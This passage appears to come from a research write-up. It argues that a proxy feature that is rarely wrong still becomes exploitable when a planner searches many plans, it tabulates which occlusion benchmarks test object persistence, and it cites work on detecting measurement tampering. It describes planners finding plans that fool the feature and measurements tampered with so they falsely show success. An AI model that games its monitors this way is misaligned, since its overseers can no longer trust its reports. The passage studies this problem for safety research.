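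A feature that is wrong about very few plans could be adequate for a planner that compares a handful of options but useless for one that searches widely. Suppose one plan in 10,000 lets a thief take the diamond but still gives the feature its highest value, and no plan that keeps the diamond safe scores as high. A planner that compares 100 randomly chosen plans has about a 1% chance of encountering such a plan. With 10,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is over 99.99%.

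| Requirement | Tests that bear on it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Persists through hiding | Belief probe, closed boxes, PersistBench's existence score | Whether the same feature represents the object before, during and after hiding |
| Follows hidden change | StEvo-Bench, WRBench, PersistBench's motion score | Whether a model that shows the right change has a feature for it that a goal could use |
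| Yields to contrary evidence | Coins removed from a hand, the empty reveal after training on boxes | Whether the model revises its prediction when two sources of evidence conflict |
| Drives predictions | Edits to the discs in Rayworld | Whether an edit to an object that stays hidden changes where it later reappears |
| Survives optimization | None of the occlusion tests | How often a planner finds actions that raise the feature's value without protecting the object |

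The closest work on optimization uses language models. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Fabien Roger and colleagues (2023) built text datasets in which tampering can make several measurements all indicate success, and tested whether detectors could tell these cases from real success. A detector that works on a fixed dataset could still fail against a planner that searches for cases the detector gets wrong, so a test of a diamond feature would need to include the planner.
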